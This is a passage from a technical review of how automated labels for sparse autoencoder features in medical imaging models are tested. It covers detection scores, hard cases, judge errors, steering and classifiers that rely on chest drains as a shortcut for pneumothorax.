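Suppose a feature responds to drains but is labelled "pneumothorax". The test uses 100 films that activate the feature, 90 of which also show a pneumothorax. If the tester compares these with 100 inactive films picked at random, perhaps two of those will show an untreated pneumothorax, whereas all 100 could show one if the tester uses matched low-activation images instead.

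| Inactive films in the test | F1 of "pneumothorax" | F1 of "chest drain" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random, 2 with an untreated pneumothorax | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 100 matched, all with an untreated pneumothorax | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The wrong label looks excellent on the random films but does worse than a label that fits every film when tested on the matched ones. Meissen and colleagues found that matched images did not help a labelling model write better labels, but these images still belong in a test, where their purpose is to catch a label that is already wrong. A tester would need to report both scores, because few films in a hospital are as difficult as the matched ones, so the matched score doesn't estimate how often the label would be wrong there.

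Hard cases are difficult to find automatically. EleutherAI looked for them among examples that activate similar features, but put the results in an appendix because the method didn't properly account for features that are active together. For chest films, a radiologist could instead choose hard cases by hand for the few most important features.

### Ratings, generated images and multiple choice

Bouanani and colleagues correlated a feature's activations with a second model's ratings of how well the label fit. This method uses the strength of the activation instead of treating the feature as on or off. Oikarinen and colleagues compared correlation with other measures on neurons whose correct label they already knew, such as the output neuron for a given class. Correlation was the best at ranking correct labels above wrong ones, but it lost this advantage when half of the examples came from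 the very highest activations.

A low correlation is hard to interpret, though. The label may be wrong, the feature may not follow a pattern that words can describe, or the second model may fail to detect what the label describes. Their best score on skin lesions, 0.25, could be due to any of these.

Kopf and colleagues' test, CoSy, compares how strongly the feature activates on pictures generated from the label and on a control set of ordinary photographs. One of its two scores, *AUC*, is the share of all possible pairs of a generated picture and a control photograph in which the generated picture activates the feature more strongly. Chance gives 0.5. On the output neurons of one photograph classifier, the correct class names scored 0.98 on average and random class names 0.47. The test is still used, for example in *LINE* (2026), a method for labelling neurons in vision models.

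Testing a label on pictures generated from it favours labels that are too narrow. If a feature for chest drains were labelled "left-sided chest drain", the generated pictures would all activate it, and the test would include no right-sided drains to show what the label leaves out. A medical version of the test would also need a generator that draws accurate films. If most pneumothorax films in the generator's training data show a drain, it could add a drain whenever the prompt is "pneumothorax". A feature for drains would then respond strongly, and the wrong label "pneumothorax" would pass.

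In a multiple-choice test, the judge sees a feature's images and picks the true label from a list. Wesp and colleagues asked the judge to rank five candidate labels: the true one and four distractors taken from other features chosen at random. The judge ranked the true label much higher than the average rank of 3 expected from guessing. But the distractors could describe another part of the body or another type of scan, so the judge could often find the true label without checking its details. For a drain feature, useful distractors would be "pneumothorax" and "feeding tube". The judge also saw no low-activation images, so the test could not reveal whether a label was too broad.

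*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes testing the feature without a label, since choices made while writing labels can influence their scores. In one such test, the judge sees several examples that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. If the judge can't, a label's poor detection score is probably due to the feature rather than the label's wording. Because the test doesn't use a label, it gives no reason to trust any particular one.

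### Clinicians as judges

A radiologist can recognise findings that a general-purpose model misses, but the test has to be blind. The radiologist would see films that do and don't activate the feature, in random order and without the activations or heatmaps, and mark whether the label applies to each. The tester would then calculate precision and recall as for an automated judge. Mixing in labels from other features would show how often the radiologist accepts an unrelated label. Having a second radiologist read the same films would show how much of the error comes from disagreement between readers. Wesp and colleagues used no clinicians in their tests and call expert evaluation a key next step.

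For features of language models, automated scores agree moderately well with human ratings. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate on a four-point scale how well 81 labels described 700 passages. The detection score had a rank correlation of 0.59 with these ratings. A stricter test, in which the judge checks whether the program has highlighted the right words in a passage, had a correlation of 0.69. The raters read ordinary text, so neither figure measures how closely an automated judge would agree with a radiologist about an X-ray.

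### What counts as better than chance

A label's score means little without a comparison. The easiest comparison is to give each feature another feature's label and run the test again, as EleutherAI and Paulo and colleagues did. If "pacemaker" scores nearly as well as "chest drain" on a chest drain feature, the test is probably measuring something that all sick patients' X-rays have in common.

The test images must also differ from those used to write the label. Otherwise, a label that fits only those examples could pass. Bouzid and colleagues wrote each label from 50 examples and tested it on 200 others, but Wesp and colleagues gave their judge the same five images as the labelling model. Test scans should also come from different patients. If a program picks the best of several hundred candidate labels, the chosen label needs a final score on new images, because some candidates will have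 done well by luck.

An untrained model gives a stricter baseline. Wesp and colleagues had one, the encoder with random weights, but left it out of the multiple-choice test because its features showed so little structure, so it is unclear how well labels for meaningless features would have scored.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made this baseline part of the score. They used existing human annotations of 312 bird attributes, such as a striped belly, and of the objects in a large collection of everyday photographs. For each attribute, the program finds the autoencoder feature for which the images that activate it best match the annotated ones, measured by F1. An autoencoder may divide "striped belly" between a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies, so the program can also combine up to three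 features, each time adding the one that best covers the annotated images still missing. Combining features consistently improved the match.

The more features an autoencoder has, the more likely it is that one of them will match an attribute by accident. Suppose each meaningless feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching a given attribute well. An autoencoder with 128 such features would have at least one good match for 12 per cent of attributes, and one with 4,096 features would have one for 98 per cent. Klotz and colleagues therefore run the same search on an autoencoder with random weights and subtract its score:

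$$\Delta = F_1(\text{trained}) - F_1(\text{untrained})$$

After the subtraction, larger autoencoders did not always score higher. On the bird images, one of the four designs scored highest with 512 features and another with 256, and both scored lower with more features. All four designs scored well below simple detectors trained for each attribute directly on the encoder's numbers, so the features had captured only part of what the encoder represents.

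Three other measures could also give a good score to an autoencoder that has learned nothing. Of the two that measure whether a feature has a single meaning, one barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, and the other failed to distinguish them on the birds. The third, which checks whether similar images stay close together, scored the untrained autoencoder higher than the trained ones.

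The study did not involve medical images or written labels, but radiologists' annotations could be used in the same way. If radiologists had marked drains and collapsed lungs on several thousand films, a program could test every label that mentions either without an AI judge. As with older methods that use annotated regions, the program couldn't test labels for anything left unmarked, and any errors in the annotations would carry over into the results. A good match also shows only a correlation. When Klotz and colleagues tested autoencoders by editing one attribute of an image at a time, some larger ones matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits.

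### Would the same label come out again?

A label is weak evidence if it changes whenever someone reruns the program, even if it scores well. Paulo and colleagues varied their labelling procedure on more than 500 language-model features. Scores changed little when they switched labelling models from Llama 3.1 70B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or used a different collection of text from the one used to train the autoencoder. Similar scores don't show that the labels kept the same meaning, since "pneumothorax" and "chest drain" scored 0.94 and 1.00 on the easy test above.

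Applying both labels to the same films and counting how often they disagree is a better check than comparing their wording, since "chest drain" and "intercostal tube" mean the same thing. The films should include hard cases, because "pneumothorax" and "chest drain" will agree on most treated patients.

The probe set can also determine whether a feature gets a label. Paulo and colleagues found that, in one language-model autoencoder with 131,000 features, an average of 15 per cent of the features in each layer were never active on their sample of 10 million tokens (words or parts of words). The figure was only 1 per cent on text closer to the autoencoder's training data. A hospital that relabels features using its own films could have no examples from which to label some of the developer's features.

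Retraining the autoencoder causes larger changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, using the same language model and the same text in the same order. They paired the features of the two autoencoders to maximise similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched its partner's. Only 30 per cent of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features in each autoencoder, and 42 per cent for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Across nine autoencoders for the smaller model, about 35 per cent of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. The Top-K variant, common in the medical studies, was less stable than the older design, which penalises activations.

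A high detection score does not rule this out. One feature's label, about abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87. Its closest match in the second autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words, and that feature's label scored 0.56. Features that several autoencoders share did score higher on average. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way of dividing up a model's internal state, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

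Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70 per cent of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,000 features. When the training text differed, pairs of autoencoders shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. According to their theory, small autoencoders learn the most common features in their training data, and larger ones add rarer features. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's result, since a large autoencoder can contain a stable core of common features and many others that vary. If the theory also holds for medical images, features for rare findings would be among the least likely to reappear in another autoencoder.

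For sign-off, a change in the list of features is therefore not evidence that the classifier has changed. If a developer retrains the autoencoder and "chest drain" disappears from the list, the classifier may still rely on drains as before. Similarly, the classifier may have used a newly listed shortcut all along.

### When the labelling model and the judge make the same mistake

Most automated tests assume that the judge can recognise what the label describes. A judge with the same weaknesses as the labelling model will tend to approve that model's mistakes. Wesp and colleagues used MedGemma 27B for both roles, in separate runs with different prompts. This prevents the judge from carrying over context from the labelling run, but it still has the same training and the same gaps in what it can recognise. EleutherAI also used one model, Llama 3 70B, for both roles in most of its experiments.

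Even hard cases may not reveal a mistake that the labelling model and the judge share. Suppose one model does both jobs. It has learned to treat a chest drain as a sign of pneumothorax, and it can't detect the thin edge of a collapsed lung. It labels the drain feature "pneumothorax". When it judges that label, it accepts all 100 active films, including the 10 with no pneumothorax, because they all show a drain. It rejects the 100 matched films of untreated pneumothorax because it detects nothing abnormal in them. The wrong label gets a perfect F1 of 1.00, where a competent judge would have given it 0.62.

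A judge from another model family would help if it made different mistakes. EleutherAI found that Llama and Claude gave similar detection scores for text features, which could mean that both were right or that both had the same weaknesses. Bouzid and colleagues gave their labelling model and judge only text, because other researchers had questioned how reliably GPT-4 models interpret chest X-rays. Their test therefore depends on what that text mentions.

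The most direct safeguard is to test the judge before using it to test labels. Radiologists would mark drains and collapsed lungs on films from treated and untreated patients, and the judge would have to find both the drains and the collapsed lungs. The model in the example would fail on films of untreated pneumothorax.

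## How accurate have the labels been on medical models?

When researchers scored automated labels individually on chest X-ray models, only a small minority predicted their features well. Higher figures come from studies that tested features chosen because they looked easy to label. One of the models writes reports and the others are encoders. None is a classifier in clinical use, so labels for a classifier's features could be more or less accurate.

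### Scoring nearly every feature

Bouzid and colleagues labelled the features of MAIRA-2, a model that drafts the findings section of a chest X-ray report. It uses the X-ray, the reason for the examination and, where available, an earlier X-ray and report. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on MAIRA-2's middle layer, using 158,555 examples from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with their reports.

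MAIRA-2 processes words and images as one sequence of tokens, so each feature has a value at every token instead of one per film. The team kept only the last token of each film, to avoid interpreting part of an image. In one example with three films, 176 tokens remained, nearly all of them text. A feature can therefore respond to a phrase in a report as easily as to something visible on a film.

GPT-4o wrote each label from 25 passages that strongly activated the feature and 25 that did not activate it, with a placeholder replacing each film. It then judged the label on passages from other patients. The active passages in this test came from the top fifth of the activation range, so the scores do not cover weak activations.

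The team labelled and scored 16,299 features, 99.5 per cent of the total. Only 288 (1.8 per cent) had an F1 above 0.75, while 7,500 (46 per cent) scored below 0.5. A score of 0.6 is not evidence that a label works, because a judge who accepts every passage gets 0.67.

| What the label describes | F1 |
|---|---|
| Raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the diaphragm) | 0.97 |
| Pigtail catheter, present or repositioned | 0.95 |
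| The word "however" in the findings | 0.93 |
| Twisted or calcified aorta | 0.89 |
| Changes after removal of a chest tube, especially pneumothorax | 0.86 |
| Comparison of current and earlier films | 0.50 |
| Enlarged heart, often with changes in the lung vessels | 0.43 |

The feature for a raised hemidiaphragm was active on only 159 of 500,000 tokens. When a feature is this rare, a label can score 0.97 on a balanced test even if most of the tokens that fit the label don't activate the feature.

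Another feature's label, about the placement or removal of chest tubes, scored about 0.95. This is good evidence that the feature is active where the text mentions chest tubes, but it does not show that the feature is active on a film with a tube that the text does not mention, because neither the labelling model nor the judge was given any films. The label about chest tube removal and pneumothorax also combines a treatment with the disease it treats, which is the ambiguity a radiologist would most want a label to resolve.

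Many of the low-scoring labels were vague. GPT-4o gave 17 features the same label about comparing current and earlier images, and that label scored 0.50. Even the 61 features that scored above 0.85 included seven apparent repetitions, such as two features for a raised hemidiaphragm.

A better procedure might have produced more good labels. Bouzid and colleagues suggest using a vision-language model that can read chest films and choosing harder inactive examples. They also found that they had trained the autoencoder with its groups of features in the wrong order, which appears to have made the features slightly less interpretable. Adding the report's description of the film to each passage did not help, perhaps because many passages already contained part of it.

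To label each feature of the MedCLIP encoder, Renzulli and colleagues gave a small version of MedGemma films instead of text. It received the 15 films with the highest activation and 15 from the middle of the ranking. They prompted it to describe what all 30 had in common, so none served as a comparison. The same model then judged the label on 30 active films and 30 inactive ones chosen at random. Twenty-one distinct labels were right on at least 70 per cent of films, and the best was right on 82 per cent.

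With 60 films, 70 per cent means 42 correct answers. A judge who guessed on every film would do that well on about one label in 750. About 30 per cent of the 8,192 features were never active, leaving roughly 5,700. If the team tested all of those, about eight labels would reach 70 per cent by guessing alone. When Renzulli and colleagues repeated the test with the labels shuffled among the features, high scores became rarer, so luck doesn't explain the result as a whole, though it could explain some of the labels near the threshold.

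The 21 labels also overlap. Nine mention oedema (fluid in the lung tissue), and two describe fluid beside the right lung and differ only in whether it has "possible loculations" or "loculations" (separate pockets). A developer using the labels to list what MedCLIP responds to would get a short list of mostly common findings.

In a check that did not depend on MedGemma, the autoencoder's features were slightly more specific to particular diagnoses than MedCLIP's raw neurons. Renzulli and colleagues correlated each feature with the diagnoses attached to the films, then measured how evenly its correlations were spread across them. A feature correlated with only one diagnosis would score 0 bits, and one correlated equally with 14 would score 3.8. The autoencoder's features averaged 2.25 and the raw neurons 2.38. Most features were therefore still correlated with several diagnoses, but even a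 feature with a single meaning can be, because one finding often accompanies several diseases.

No clinician checked the labels in either study. Renzulli and colleagues write that validation by medical experts is still necessary.

### Changing a feature to see what happens

A label can also be tested by changing the feature's value. If a feature really stands for fluid beside the lung, raising it should make a report generator describe more fluid and leave the rest of the report alone. Researchers call this *steering*. Bouzid and colleagues steered MAIRA-2 by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's internal state at every token:

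$$h' = h + \alpha\, w_i$$

Here $h$ is the internal state, $w_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $\alpha$ is the strength, set to 10 to increase the feature and −10 to suppress it. GPT-4o compared the reports with and without this change. It gave one score for differences related to the label and another for all other differences, and any score above 0.1 counted as a difference.

To see the best that steering could achieve, the team chose 67 features with high label scores, including some extra ones that were frequently active. They then increased each feature on 7,906 examinations. Even for the most successful feature, only 11.3 per cent of reports changed solely in the way its label described. Across all the features, about 35 per cent of reports did not change, and most of the remaining changes were wholly or partly unrelated to the label. For three features, more than half of the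 reports changed in unrelated ways and almost none changed as the label described.

One of those three had a label about notifying someone of findings by telephone, with an F1 of 0.86. In a published example, the original report said there was no pneumothorax. After steering, it described a small pneumothorax on the right and fluid on the left, and still mentioned no telephone call. A radiologist who trusted the label would have expected a harmless change in wording.

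Some side effects of steering are medically reasonable. When Bouzid and colleagues increased a feature for fluid beside the lung, one report gained a mention of both the fluid and a partly collapsed area of lung, which often occur together. Steering also can't add fluid to a report that already describes plenty of it, so an accurate label can appear to fail. Other failures may come from the autoencoder, from changing every token by the same amount, or from GPT-4o's judgement. Frequently active features tended to respond better to steering, with a rank correlation of 0.40 across 50 features. They think this may be because MAIRA-2 has learned those features better.

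These results don't invalidate the detection scores, because a label can predict when a feature is active but still predict poorly how the feature affects the output. The steering results are more relevant than the detection scores for anyone who hopes to correct a model by turning off a feature labelled "chest drain".

Abdulaal and colleagues had earlier run a similar test with pictures, on the encoder behind their report generator SAE-Rad. They trained an image generator to redraw a chest X-ray from the encoder's internal numbers, then generated one image with the pacemaker feature raised and another with it set back to zero. They did the same with a feature for an enlarged heart, and report that both sets of images changed in line with their labels. This is more direct evidence than a detection score, because the images show what the feature contributes. But the team picked the two features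 by looking through high-activation images, and both concern large, obvious things, so the experiment gives no indication of how accurate the other 49,150 labels are.

### Testing the most coherent features

Wesp and colleagues report the highest scores, for features of two encoders that they ran on CT and MRI images. They trained many autoencoders, and for each encoder they selected one with 8,192 features. They then labelled the 100 features with the highest value of

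$$M = C \times S$$

The first term, $C$, measures how much the organs shown in a feature's ten highest-activation images overlap. For each pair of images, it divides the number of organs visible in both by the number visible in either, and averages the results over all pairs. If one image shows the liver, spleen and a kidney and the other shows only the liver and kidney, the pair scores two thirds. The second term, $S$, is higher when the ten images together show fewer different organs.

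In the multiple-choice test, the judge ranked the true label first out of five for 83 of the 100 features of DINOv3, a general-purpose encoder, and for 70 of the 100 features of BiomedParse, which is specialised for medical images. Guessing would put the true label first for about 20 features in each model. The judge ranked the true label first or second for 94 DINOv3 features and 87 BiomedParse features.

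These are good results on an easy version of the task. Telling the true label from four random ones is already easy, and the formula makes it easier by picking features whose strongest images show the same few organs. The dataset also contains no pathology, so the test can't show whether a label would correctly distinguish a tumour from a cyst.

The other features were probably harder to label. Wesp and colleagues compared each feature's coherence with the average for random sets of ten images. In the selected autoencoders, 3,682 BiomedParse features and 3,577 DINOv3 features exceeded that average. This is a low standard, since a random set would exceed the average about half the time. The 100 features with tested labels are less than 3 per cent of those that met it.

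They also tried using the labels to search for images. They gave a language model the request "Axial CT of the abdomen and retroperitoneum in an elderly patient", and it picked the features whose labels fitted and looked for images with similar activations. The search found abdominal CT images with DINOv3's features but chest images with BiomedParse's. None of BiomedParse's features was specific to abdominal CT, and the language model had chosen labels that mixed CT with MRI. This was a single search, but it shows that labels can do well on multiple choice and still have gaps that matter in use.

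Developers can't assume that training on medical images will by itself make a model easier to label. DINOv3's features were more coherent and had better labels than the medical encoder's.

### What clinicians checked

Clinicians took part in some of this research but rarely judged the automated labels. Abdulaal and colleagues come closest to an exception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled each of their 49,152 features by describing what the radiologists' reports on the ten highest-activation films had in common. It received no reports from low-activation films. For a new film, Claude wrote a report from the labels of the active features, about 14 on average.

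The quality of these reports is indirect evidence about the labels. On RadFact, which measures how well the statements in two reports support each other, SAE-Rad scored 37.2, the report generator CheXagent scored 36.9, and MAIRA-2 scored 50.4. Copying the report of the most similar training film scored 30.0. On a measure that weights 14 chest findings equally, SAE-Rad's lead over CheXagent was much larger (34.3 to 22.5), and MAIRA-2 scored 41.6.

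Useless labels could not have produced those scores, but the scores can't show which labels are wrong. A report may omit a finding because the encoder missed it, because the label was too vague or because Claude left it out. Some wrong labels would even improve the reports. If a feature responds to chest drains but is labelled "pneumothorax", the report will be right about most patients who have a drain because of a pneumothorax.

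In a smaller comparison on 60 films, the autoencoder with 49,152 features led to better reports than one with half or twice as many. Abdulaal and colleagues suggest that very specific features are harder to describe because radiologists' reports don't contain enough detail. An autoencoder that separates findings more finely could therefore have less accurate labels.

In the reader study, one radiologist reviewed 30 reports on ten films, ten each from SAE-Rad, CheXagent and the copying method, without knowing which system had written each report. The radiologist edited or deleted 45 of SAE-Rad's 59 sentences. Three of those 45 corrections had significant clinical impact, compared with eight of 52 for CheXagent and five of 35 for copying. These numbers are too small to rank the systems with confidence. The radiologist never saw the feature labels, so the study measured only the finished reports.

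In *CytoSAE*, a study of blood cells, an expert examined individual features in place of a labelling model. Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 49,152 features on an encoder called DinoBloom, using 41,906 images of single cells. They sampled 50 features from the few thousand with high average activations. A specialist in cell appearance with about 15 years of experience looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly and noted whether they had a meaningful theme. The team reports that the specialist confirmed various relevant features, such as one for a type of white blood cell with large granules, but doesn't say how many of the 50 passed.

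The team does report numbers for a harder question, which is what features distinguish two genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia, CBFB::MYH11 and PML::RARA. They took the 50 features most characteristic of each subtype and asked experts whether these showed something specific to the disease that a specialist would recognise. The experts agreed for 32 of the 50 CBFB::MYH11 features, but for only 10 of the 50 PML::RARA features. They accepted the highest-ranked features at about the same rate overall, with five of the top ten for CBFB::MYH11 and four of the top ten for PML::RARA.

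Nobody knows what the other 40 PML::RARA features respond to. They might reflect differences in staining between laboratories, or real signs of the disease that specialists haven't learned to look for. Classification accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right. A simple classifier that used the features to sort 189 people into four subtypes and a healthy group did about as well as an earlier deep-learning method, with an F1 of 0.83 averaged over the groups. An automated labelling model would have written a plausible label for each of the 40, and readers would not have known that experts found nothing recognisable in them.

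In pathology, researchers can compare features with tumours that people have outlined on the slides. Tamura, Zhang and colleagues, in *Patch-level phenotype identification via weakly supervised neuron selection in sparse autoencoders*, used no labelling model and wrote no text. They looked for one feature that could stand for "tumour", knowing only which slides contained one. They divided each slide into small patches and took the feature's largest activation on any patch as its value for the slide. Then they compared slides with and without a tumour:

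$$t_j = \frac{\bar{a}_j^{+} - \bar{a}_j^{-}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_{+,j}^2}{n_+} + \dfrac{s_{-,j}^2}{n_-}}}$$

The numerator is the difference between feature $j$'s average values on the $n_+$ slides with a tumour and the $n_-$ slides without one. The denominator is the uncertainty in that difference, calculated from the variances $s^2$ within each group. Tamura and colleagues kept the feature with the most statistically significant difference.

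The researchers then checked whether the feature was active in the right places, using the Dice score, which is F1 applied to areas of tissue. On Camelyon16, a set of 399 lymph node slides from patients with breast cancer, the feature scored 0.61. The best method for highlighting the regions most important to a slide's classification scored 0.56. On prostate slides from two institutions, the feature scored 0.57, about the same as the best alternative. At these scores, the feature finds much of the tumour but is far from tracing its outline.

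With two other encoders, the same procedure still returned the feature that best separated the slides by diagnosis, but that feature did not clearly distinguish tumour patches from normal ones. Labelling it "tumour" because of its association with the diagnosis would have been misleading, and the problem showed up only when the feature was checked against the outlines. Many hospitals have slide diagnoses in their records, but outlines take experts a long time to draw.

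Other pathology studies have relied on people to say what features mean. Tamura and colleagues describe earlier work by Le and colleagues, which found features that correlate with cell types, and the ProtoMIL system, which lets pathologists inspect features and switch off any that look spurious. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) mentions a study in which pathologists interpreted the features of Virchow2, an encoder of tissue slides, to audit and steer the model. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) uses named features to grade prostate cancer. Expert review could provide the reference answers needed to check automated labels, but at two minutes per feature, an expert would need about 1,600 hours to review 49,152 features.

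### What share of the features did each study test?

The accuracy figures are hard to compare because the studies tested such different shares of their features.

| Study | Features in the autoencoder | Features tested | How the team chose them | Clinicians' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouzid and colleagues | 16,384 | 16,299 (99.5%) | All with enough examples | None |
| Wesp and colleagues | 8,192 for each encoder | 100 for each encoder (1.2%) | Most coherent | None |
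| Renzulli and colleagues | 8,192 | Number not given | Reported the 21 best distinct labels | None |
| Abdulaal and colleagues | 49,152 | 2 (0.004%) | By looking at images | One radiologist read reports, not labels |
| Dasdelen and colleagues | 49,152 | 150 at most (0.3%) | 50 sampled from those with high activations, 100 that separated two leukaemias | Experts judged the features |
| Tamura and colleagues | 2,048 for the lymph node slides | 1 (0.05%) | Strongest link to the diagnosis | None in judging the feature |

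The skin-lesion study by Bouanani and colleagues belongs with the selective ones, since it covered 64 features.

The MAIRA-2 results show how much selection can affect apparent accuracy. If Bouzid and colleagues had published only their 100 best labels, all would have had an F1 above 0.75 and the method would have looked reliable, even though 7,500 features in the same autoencoder scored below 0.5. Similarly, the 83 per cent success rate for DINOv3 covers only 100 coherent features, and the rate for the other 8,092 could be far lower.

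Reporting only the best labels is reasonable for showing that some features have a clear meaning. It is much less useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a classifier, because the classifier's score depends on all the features it uses, including any that are poorly labelled. In Tang and colleagues' chest X-ray classifier, each finding depends on 20 to 50 features. If good labels were as rare there as in MAIRA-2, and the classifier used features regardless of how well they could be labelled, a finding that depends on 50 features would have, on average, fewer than one whose label had an F1 above 0.75.

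## Can a label be accurate and still mislead about the diagnosis?

A radiologist who sees the label "collapsed lung" beside a high pneumothorax score will probably assume that the feature is active on films that show a collapsed lung, and that the classifier gave a high score because this lung has collapsed. Detection scores test only the first assumption. The second is true only if the score depends on the feature and the feature responds to the collapsed lung itself rather than to something that usually comes with it.

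### How "collapsed lung" can pass the test

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 films, of which 100 show a pneumothorax, and 80 of those 100 also show a chest drain. Another 10 films show a drain placed for some other reason, such as to remove fluid.

| Films | Number | Feature that responds to drains | Feature that responds to collapsed lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung and drain | 80 | Active | Active |
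| Collapsed lung, no drain | 20 | Inactive | Active |
| Drain, no collapsed lung | 10 | Active | Inactive |
| Neither | 890 | Inactive | Inactive |

If the labelling model writes "collapsed lung" for the drain feature, the wrong label still scores well. Of the 1,000 films, 100 show a collapsed lung, and the feature is active on 80 of them. It is also active on 10 films that show a drain but no collapsed lung. The label therefore has 80 per cent precision, 89 per cent recall and an F1 of 0.84. These scores assume a perfect judge and the hospital's natural mix of films, so neither a weak judge nor a balanced sample explains them. Only 30 films can be used to tell whether the feature detects collapsed lungs or drains. They are the 10 with only a drain and the 20 with only a collapsed lung, and those 20 come from the untreated patients, whom a missed diagnosis would harm most.

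An accurate label can still mislead about the diagnosis. Suppose a classifier has two correctly labelled features, one for a collapsed lung and one for the chest drain used to treat it. The lung feature adds 0.3 to the pneumothorax score, the drain feature adds 2, and the classifier reports a pneumothorax when the total exceeds 1. A treated patient with both scores 2.3, but an untreated patient scores only 0.3, so the classifier misses the pneumothorax. If the screen for the treated patient showed only "collapsed lung", the label would be accurate, but 2 of the 2.3 points would have come from the drain.

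### Evidence that classifiers use shortcuts

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this problem in a research classifier for ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 films. A radiologist reviewing the classifier's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were on films without a drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax film in the test set and found that 80 per cent showed a drain.

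The classifier's overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, which matched published results. AUC is the chance that an X-ray with a pneumothorax gets a higher score than one without. It was 0.94 for pneumothoraces treated with a drain and 0.77 for those without a drain, so the classifier ranked an untreated case below an X-ray with no pneumothorax nearly four times as often as it did a treated one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator could approve such a model based on the overall figure.

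Later work supports the explanation. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance fell on the public datasets ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert when the researchers excluded films with drains. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) also attributes a performance gap between men and women in pneumothorax classifiers to drains, because the share of films with drains differs by sex. On CheXpert, the gap was significant with the natural mix of drains but not after the researchers balanced them. An auditor who saw only the gap might have looked for an anatomical feature.

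DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, concluded that recent systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on confounding factors rather than pathology. Physics World reported in *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that the team built and audited hundreds of variants of a typical model, and that performance dropped on new datasets. The team's department at the University of Washington, the Allen School (2021), reported that several hospitals had installed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, though it was unclear whether anyone used it for patients.

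Newer audits have looked for failures beyond such well-known cues. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that performance can collapse on a particular finding even when average accuracy is good, though it studies vision-language models rather than classifiers. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) examines failures that depend on properties of the image signal that hospital records don't contain. It also notes that such failures are hard to find in a network's internal numbers, because training pushes the network to ignore irrelevant variation between images. Feature labels would have the same limitation, since a sparse autoencoder can only find what those numbers still represent.

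The drain studies used research models trained on public data. They show that ordinary training can produce the shortcut, but they do not estimate how many devices on sale have it.

### Switching a feature off or on

To find out whether a score depends on a feature, a developer can remove the feature's contribution and run the rest of the classifier again. If $h$ is the internal state, $a_i$ the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its direction, the altered state is

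$$h' = h - a_i w_i$$

When the score is simply a weighted sum of the internal numbers, with weights $u$, it changes by

$$\Delta s = -a_i\,(u \cdot w_i)$$

For example, if the feature's activation is 2 and $u \cdot w_i$ is 0.7, switching the feature off lowers the score by 1.4. This test shows whether the classifier needed the feature for that score. Adding the feature to a film on which it is inactive shows whether it can raise the score when the finding is absent.

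Neither test checks whether the label is correct. Switching off a drain feature lowers the pneumothorax score by 1.4 even if the feature is mislabelled "collapsed lung", and a developer could easily mistake that drop for confirmation of the label. A developer could also make the reverse error of assuming that an accurate label predicts the feature's effect. In steering experiments on MAIRA-2, labels with good detection scores often failed to do so.

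Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, studied MedGemma 4B, a vision-language model that answers questions about chest films. They collected 158 cases in which rewording a question changed the answer between yes and no. Feature 3818, one of those that changed most between the two wordings, responded to formal phrasing. Its activation was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?", which ask the same thing. Removing the change in this feature undid, on average, 45 per cent of the shift in the model's preference between yes and no, and reversed 23 of the 158 answers.

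They then set the feature to zero for every question in a larger test. The share of questions for which at least one rewording changed the answer fell from 15.6 to 10.8 per cent, and accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points. Zeroing random features had no effect, so the improvement didn't come merely from disturbing the model. This is good evidence that the feature affects answers. But a radiologist couldn't tell from a label such as "formal clinical question" that the feature makes the model more reluctant to report a finding.

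### Editing the image

Editing a film tests the link that switching off a feature leaves out. Ideally, the program would erase the drain from a film of a treated pneumothorax, leave the lung collapsed, and record both the feature's activation and the classifier's score. For a feature labelled "collapsed lung", there are four possible results:

| Feature after the edit | Score after the edit | Likely explanation |
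|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The feature responds to the drain, and the classifier relies on the drain |
| Unchanged | Falls | The label may be right, but the classifier relies on the drain through other features |
| Falls | Unchanged | The label is wrong, but the classifier doesn't need the drain on this film |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Neither the feature nor the score depends on the drain on this film |

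A hospital can't get two films that differ only in the drain by X-raying a patient before and after treatment, because the drain also re-expands the lung. An image generator therefore has to edit the drain out of a film. If drains and collapsed lungs mostly appeared together in its training images, it may remove both. Abdulaal and colleagues' generated chest films don't solve this problem, because they were made by changing a learned feature rather than a finding such as the drain.

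Edited medical images are becoming more realistic. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a method that adds signs of disease to a healthy retinal image while keeping the patient's blood vessels and optic disc, and specialists judged the results realistic. A realistic image could still contain a second, unintended change, so someone has to compare it with the original.

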